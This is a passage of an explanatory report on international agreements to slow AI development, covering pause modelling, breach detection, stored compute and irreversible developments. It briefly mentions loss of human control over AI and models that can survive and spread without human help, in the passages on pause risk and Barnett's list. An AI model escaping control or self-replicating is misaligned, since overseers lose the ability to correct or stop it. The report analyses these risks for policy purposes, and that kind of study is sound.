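The agreement may also collapse. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a post by one of the scenario's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 7% a year, and a 25-year halt would have less than a one-in-five chance of lasting. The co-author thinks covert projects are a smaller danger, with about a 20% chance that one overtakes the agreement or comes close enough to force its members to respond. The 50% and 20% figures are personal judgements.

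### Delays that are kept and delays that are made up

A pause sets a company back by the pause's full length only if the company resumes at its old pace. If it has acquired more chips during the pause, it can make up part of the lost time.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a formula for how much it would make up. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company's compute doubles every six months, even during a pause. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a year of accumulating chips doubles it. With all times in months,

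2^(finish/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(start/12) × (2^(length/12) − 1)

Here "start" is when the pause begins, "length" is how long it lasts and "finish" is when the company reaches the final level.

A 12-month pause at the beginning moves the finish from month 18 to about month 23, so the company makes up about seven of the 12 months. If the same pause begins at month 12, the company finishes nine months late, because it has less development left to speed up. A three-year pause at the beginning delays the finish by less than 22 months, because the company then does 18 months of development in under four months.

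An agreement could preserve the delay by keeping some limits after the pause. In Gan's model, a company that normally uses half its compute for capabilities research could use an eighth after a one-year pause and progress exactly as it would have a year earlier. Larsen and Dean propose a similar cap of 15%. Lifting every limit on the same day would lose more than half of the delay.

A pause can lower risk even if the company quickly makes up the lost time afterward. Gan borrows the AI Futures Project's example of a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during a full-speed run. A one-year pause at the beginning lowers that chance by nearly five percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company later spends less time running its most dangerous models. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk. These results assume that each step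 forward is equally risky at any speed. If rushing makes the steps riskier, even an early pause could raise the risk.

### Less time to respond to a breach

Growing compute also makes an agreement harder to keep while it is still in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower's progress has two sources:

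follower's monthly progress = its own research + 10.6% of the gap between the two countries

The last term stands for what the follower learns from the leader, for instance by copying methods or distilling models. At first, this accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn as the gap closes and must rely on its own slower research, so it takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

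The 81% comes from two AI Futures Project estimates, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time. Gan calculated how much the follower must be learning from the leader for both to be true, and nobody has measured it. The result is sensitive to the lag. In a simpler version of the calculation, a four-month lag gives 94% and an eight-month lag gives 58%.

Suppose both countries pause, and the follower secretly resumes. The leader has to discover this and restart before the follower catches up. The leader has 12 months to do so if the follower cheats at the beginning, but less than six if it cheats two years later, because the follower then has far more chips and can close the same gap faster.

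Inspections can deter cheating even if they aren't certain to detect it. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a successful breach is worth 3.2 to the cheat. A 32% chance of detection in time is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. But as the catch-up time falls, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same 32% chance, which costs more.

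| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | How quickly inspectors must find a breach, on average | Would both countries pay for this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

At the assumed cost of monitoring, the countries gain too little from the agreement to pay for inspections that find a breach in less than 18 months on average, so cooperation lasts until month 18.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and inspectors can verify it, the pause becomes safer and more valuable to both, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring makes cooperation last until month 31.8, near the end of the planned three-year pause, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

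If the leader needs two months to restart its research, cooperation holds only until month 10.9. From the first day, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and at the assumed monitoring cost the two countries could not sustain an agreement at all.

All these dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the value of each outcome and the cost of monitoring without evidence for either. Under the paper's own development scenario, which has much higher risks, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The example also assumes that even a temporary lead would be decisive. In the same model, a leader that did nothing about a breach for the full three years would fall behind but still reach the final level first, because its own research is much faster. The finding that response time shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates, since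 it requires only that the follower's research capacity keep growing while the gap stays fixed.

### Whether unused chips would cause a jump

Companies that used their chips to serve customers during a pause could switch them to research and training as soon as the agreement ended.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies this to Plan A, which holds back software from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. The world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033, and that would grow another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would once have taken a year could take two weeks, and if it collapsed in 2040, the explosion could take less than a day.

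The effect is smaller but still alarming under the square-root rule in Gan's model, where an explosion that would have taken a year would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Compute would also grow by only 1.3 to 2 times a year from 2034 in Plan A, compared with four times in Gan's model, so the time to respond to a breach would shrink more slowly than in the table.

Under Plan A, some methods would go unused, as well as some chips. Companies would publish their new algorithms, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using the banned algorithms immediately. Forethought also expects the number of countries and companies with enough compute for an intelligence explosion to grow during the 2030s.

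The jump could be smaller, for two reasons. Engineers learn from each increase in the size of training runs, so a company that had not increased the size of its runs for years would probably waste some of its extra compute at first. If AI research also depends on something other than chips, such as experiments in the outside world, more chips will speed it up less. However, years under a compute limit might push researchers towards much more efficient methods, some of which would work even better with more chips.

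*Five counterintuitive insights from plan a* accepts that stored compute could make a failed agreement worse than no slowdown, but still favors building more of it. If AI improves mainly through extra chips, inspectors can see where the improvement is happening, whereas better methods leak to hidden projects. Extra compute also lets developers choose safer but less efficient designs. For example, they could keep models that reason in readable text and ban more efficient ones whose reasoning nobody can follow.

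To limit the danger, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, neither country could defend its data centres, so each would destroy its own rather than let the other seize them. Both would then rely on smaller protected stocks of chips, divided between them in roughly the same proportions as compute was before the agreement.

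Forethought doubts that this would work. A cheating country might finish an intelligence explosion, or copy its best models to another location, before anyone destroyed its data centres. The other country would also have to be willing to act, even though it would lose its own data centres. Both countries would have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could quickly replace the data centres, and by then those factories and robots might be most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate. In Plan A, China has 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%, but China would have only 8% of the protected stocks and the United States would have 80%.

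A simpler agreement would have both countries destroy a fixed share of their chips once AI reached a certain capability. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is in pieces much more easily than they can check what a working one is doing. But they would need an accurate count beforehand. If the agreement was meant to leave a country with 10% of its chips and inspectors had overlooked another 5%, the country would keep 50% more than intended. Two public estimates of how many AI chips the Chinese company Huawei made in 2025 differ by 50%. Destroying the known chips would also make hidden ones more important. A secret stock of 100,000 could be decisive if everyone else had almost none, though it matters little when they have millions.

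Forethought leans towards limiting new chips and chip factories while allowing software to improve slowly. Governments could permit more chips later if this proved too restrictive, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable ones already in use. In Gan's models, freezing compute would also stop the response time from shrinking and make companies keep the full length of any pause. But hidden projects would benefit from the better software, and Forethought is unsure which approach is safer. The choice depends partly on whether governments worry more about a sudden collapse of the agreement, which would make large stocks of chips dangerous, or about hidden projects, which gain more from new methods.

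### Which developments governments could not reverse

If an agreement lapses, governments may be unable to restore it on the old terms. Barnett's *The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that would make AI harder to restrain and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient methods; new approaches to AI, including models that gain ability by running for longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing models that can survive and spread without human help |
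| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training spread across many small sites; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes, such as a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; governments' refusal to accept inspections; weak deterrence |

Everything in the top row is either knowledge or a trained model, and people can copy both. The reversible developments mostly depend on political decisions, which can take a long time to change. A government might refuse inspections for decades before allowing them.

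These ratings imply that even a short gap in an agreement could do lasting damage. Suppose the parties lift their limits for a year and a company trains a model that can do AI research by itself. Restoring the old limit on training runs would no longer be enough. Inspectors would also have to monitor the small clusters that could run the model, which would make the agreement more expensive and intrusive.

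Barnett warns that governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until somebody trains it. Barnett therefore recommends cheap measures now, such as building location tracking into new chips and having small customers rent computing power in the cloud instead of buying hardware. Governments would need to introduce these measures carefully, because Barnett also expects some states to stockpile chips if they think a ban is coming.

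### Whether research would move elsewhere

A restriction might slow careful developers and let less careful ones take over. Companies could fall behind foreign competitors, and researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections.

In the model from Gan's work on agreements, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 29% if only the leader pauses for a year to work on safety. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the same pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

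Some restrictions on the leader raise the chance of catastrophe in the model. A monthly limit on risk raises it from 80% to 97%, because the limit slows the leader most in the late stages, when the follower can catch up and have very capable AI too. A rule that companies use only older models for research raises it to 87%. Limiting capabilities research to 5% of compute throughout, with 25% for safety, lowers it to 41%. These results suggest that gaining time late in the process, as the AI Futures Project prefers, could increase the risk if the rival doesn't slow down too.

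The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would also slow China, which relies heavily on American models and methods. Gan's equation supports this, but a follower can keep learning from existing models and methods until it catches up, while continuing its own research. The reply is therefore a good argument for a pause of some months, but it does not show that one country could stop for many years.

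Better security would make the slowdown more effective. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, extends it to only 13.3 months.

The United States could also slow down without stopping. Parrack argues that it has so much more compute than China that it could match China's pace of research with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack adds that racing also causes delays, and that OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules have too little effect on the race to matter. *America First* questions whether China could overtake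 the United States at all, on the grounds that only the United States can produce a frontier model. That claim is a weak basis for a long pause, because the best Chinese open model is only about three months behind.

An international agreement would cover the main rival but could still push researchers towards countries outside it, where they would need chips. Rodriguez and Cox write in a summary of Plan A that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. Under a complete halt, however, the open projects would have stopped, so a covert one would not need to keep up with them. If the remaining 1% of compute were 1% of the roughly 20 million AI chips made so far, it would be about 200,000 chips, a hundred times as many as DeepSeek-R1 needed for a two-month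 training run.

Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few uncooperative countries, but not if they had acquired many chips. Keeping chips out of those countries would therefore probably do more to prevent AI development from moving there than trying to stop researchers from emigrating. Governments would have to start restricting chips before the agreement took effect.
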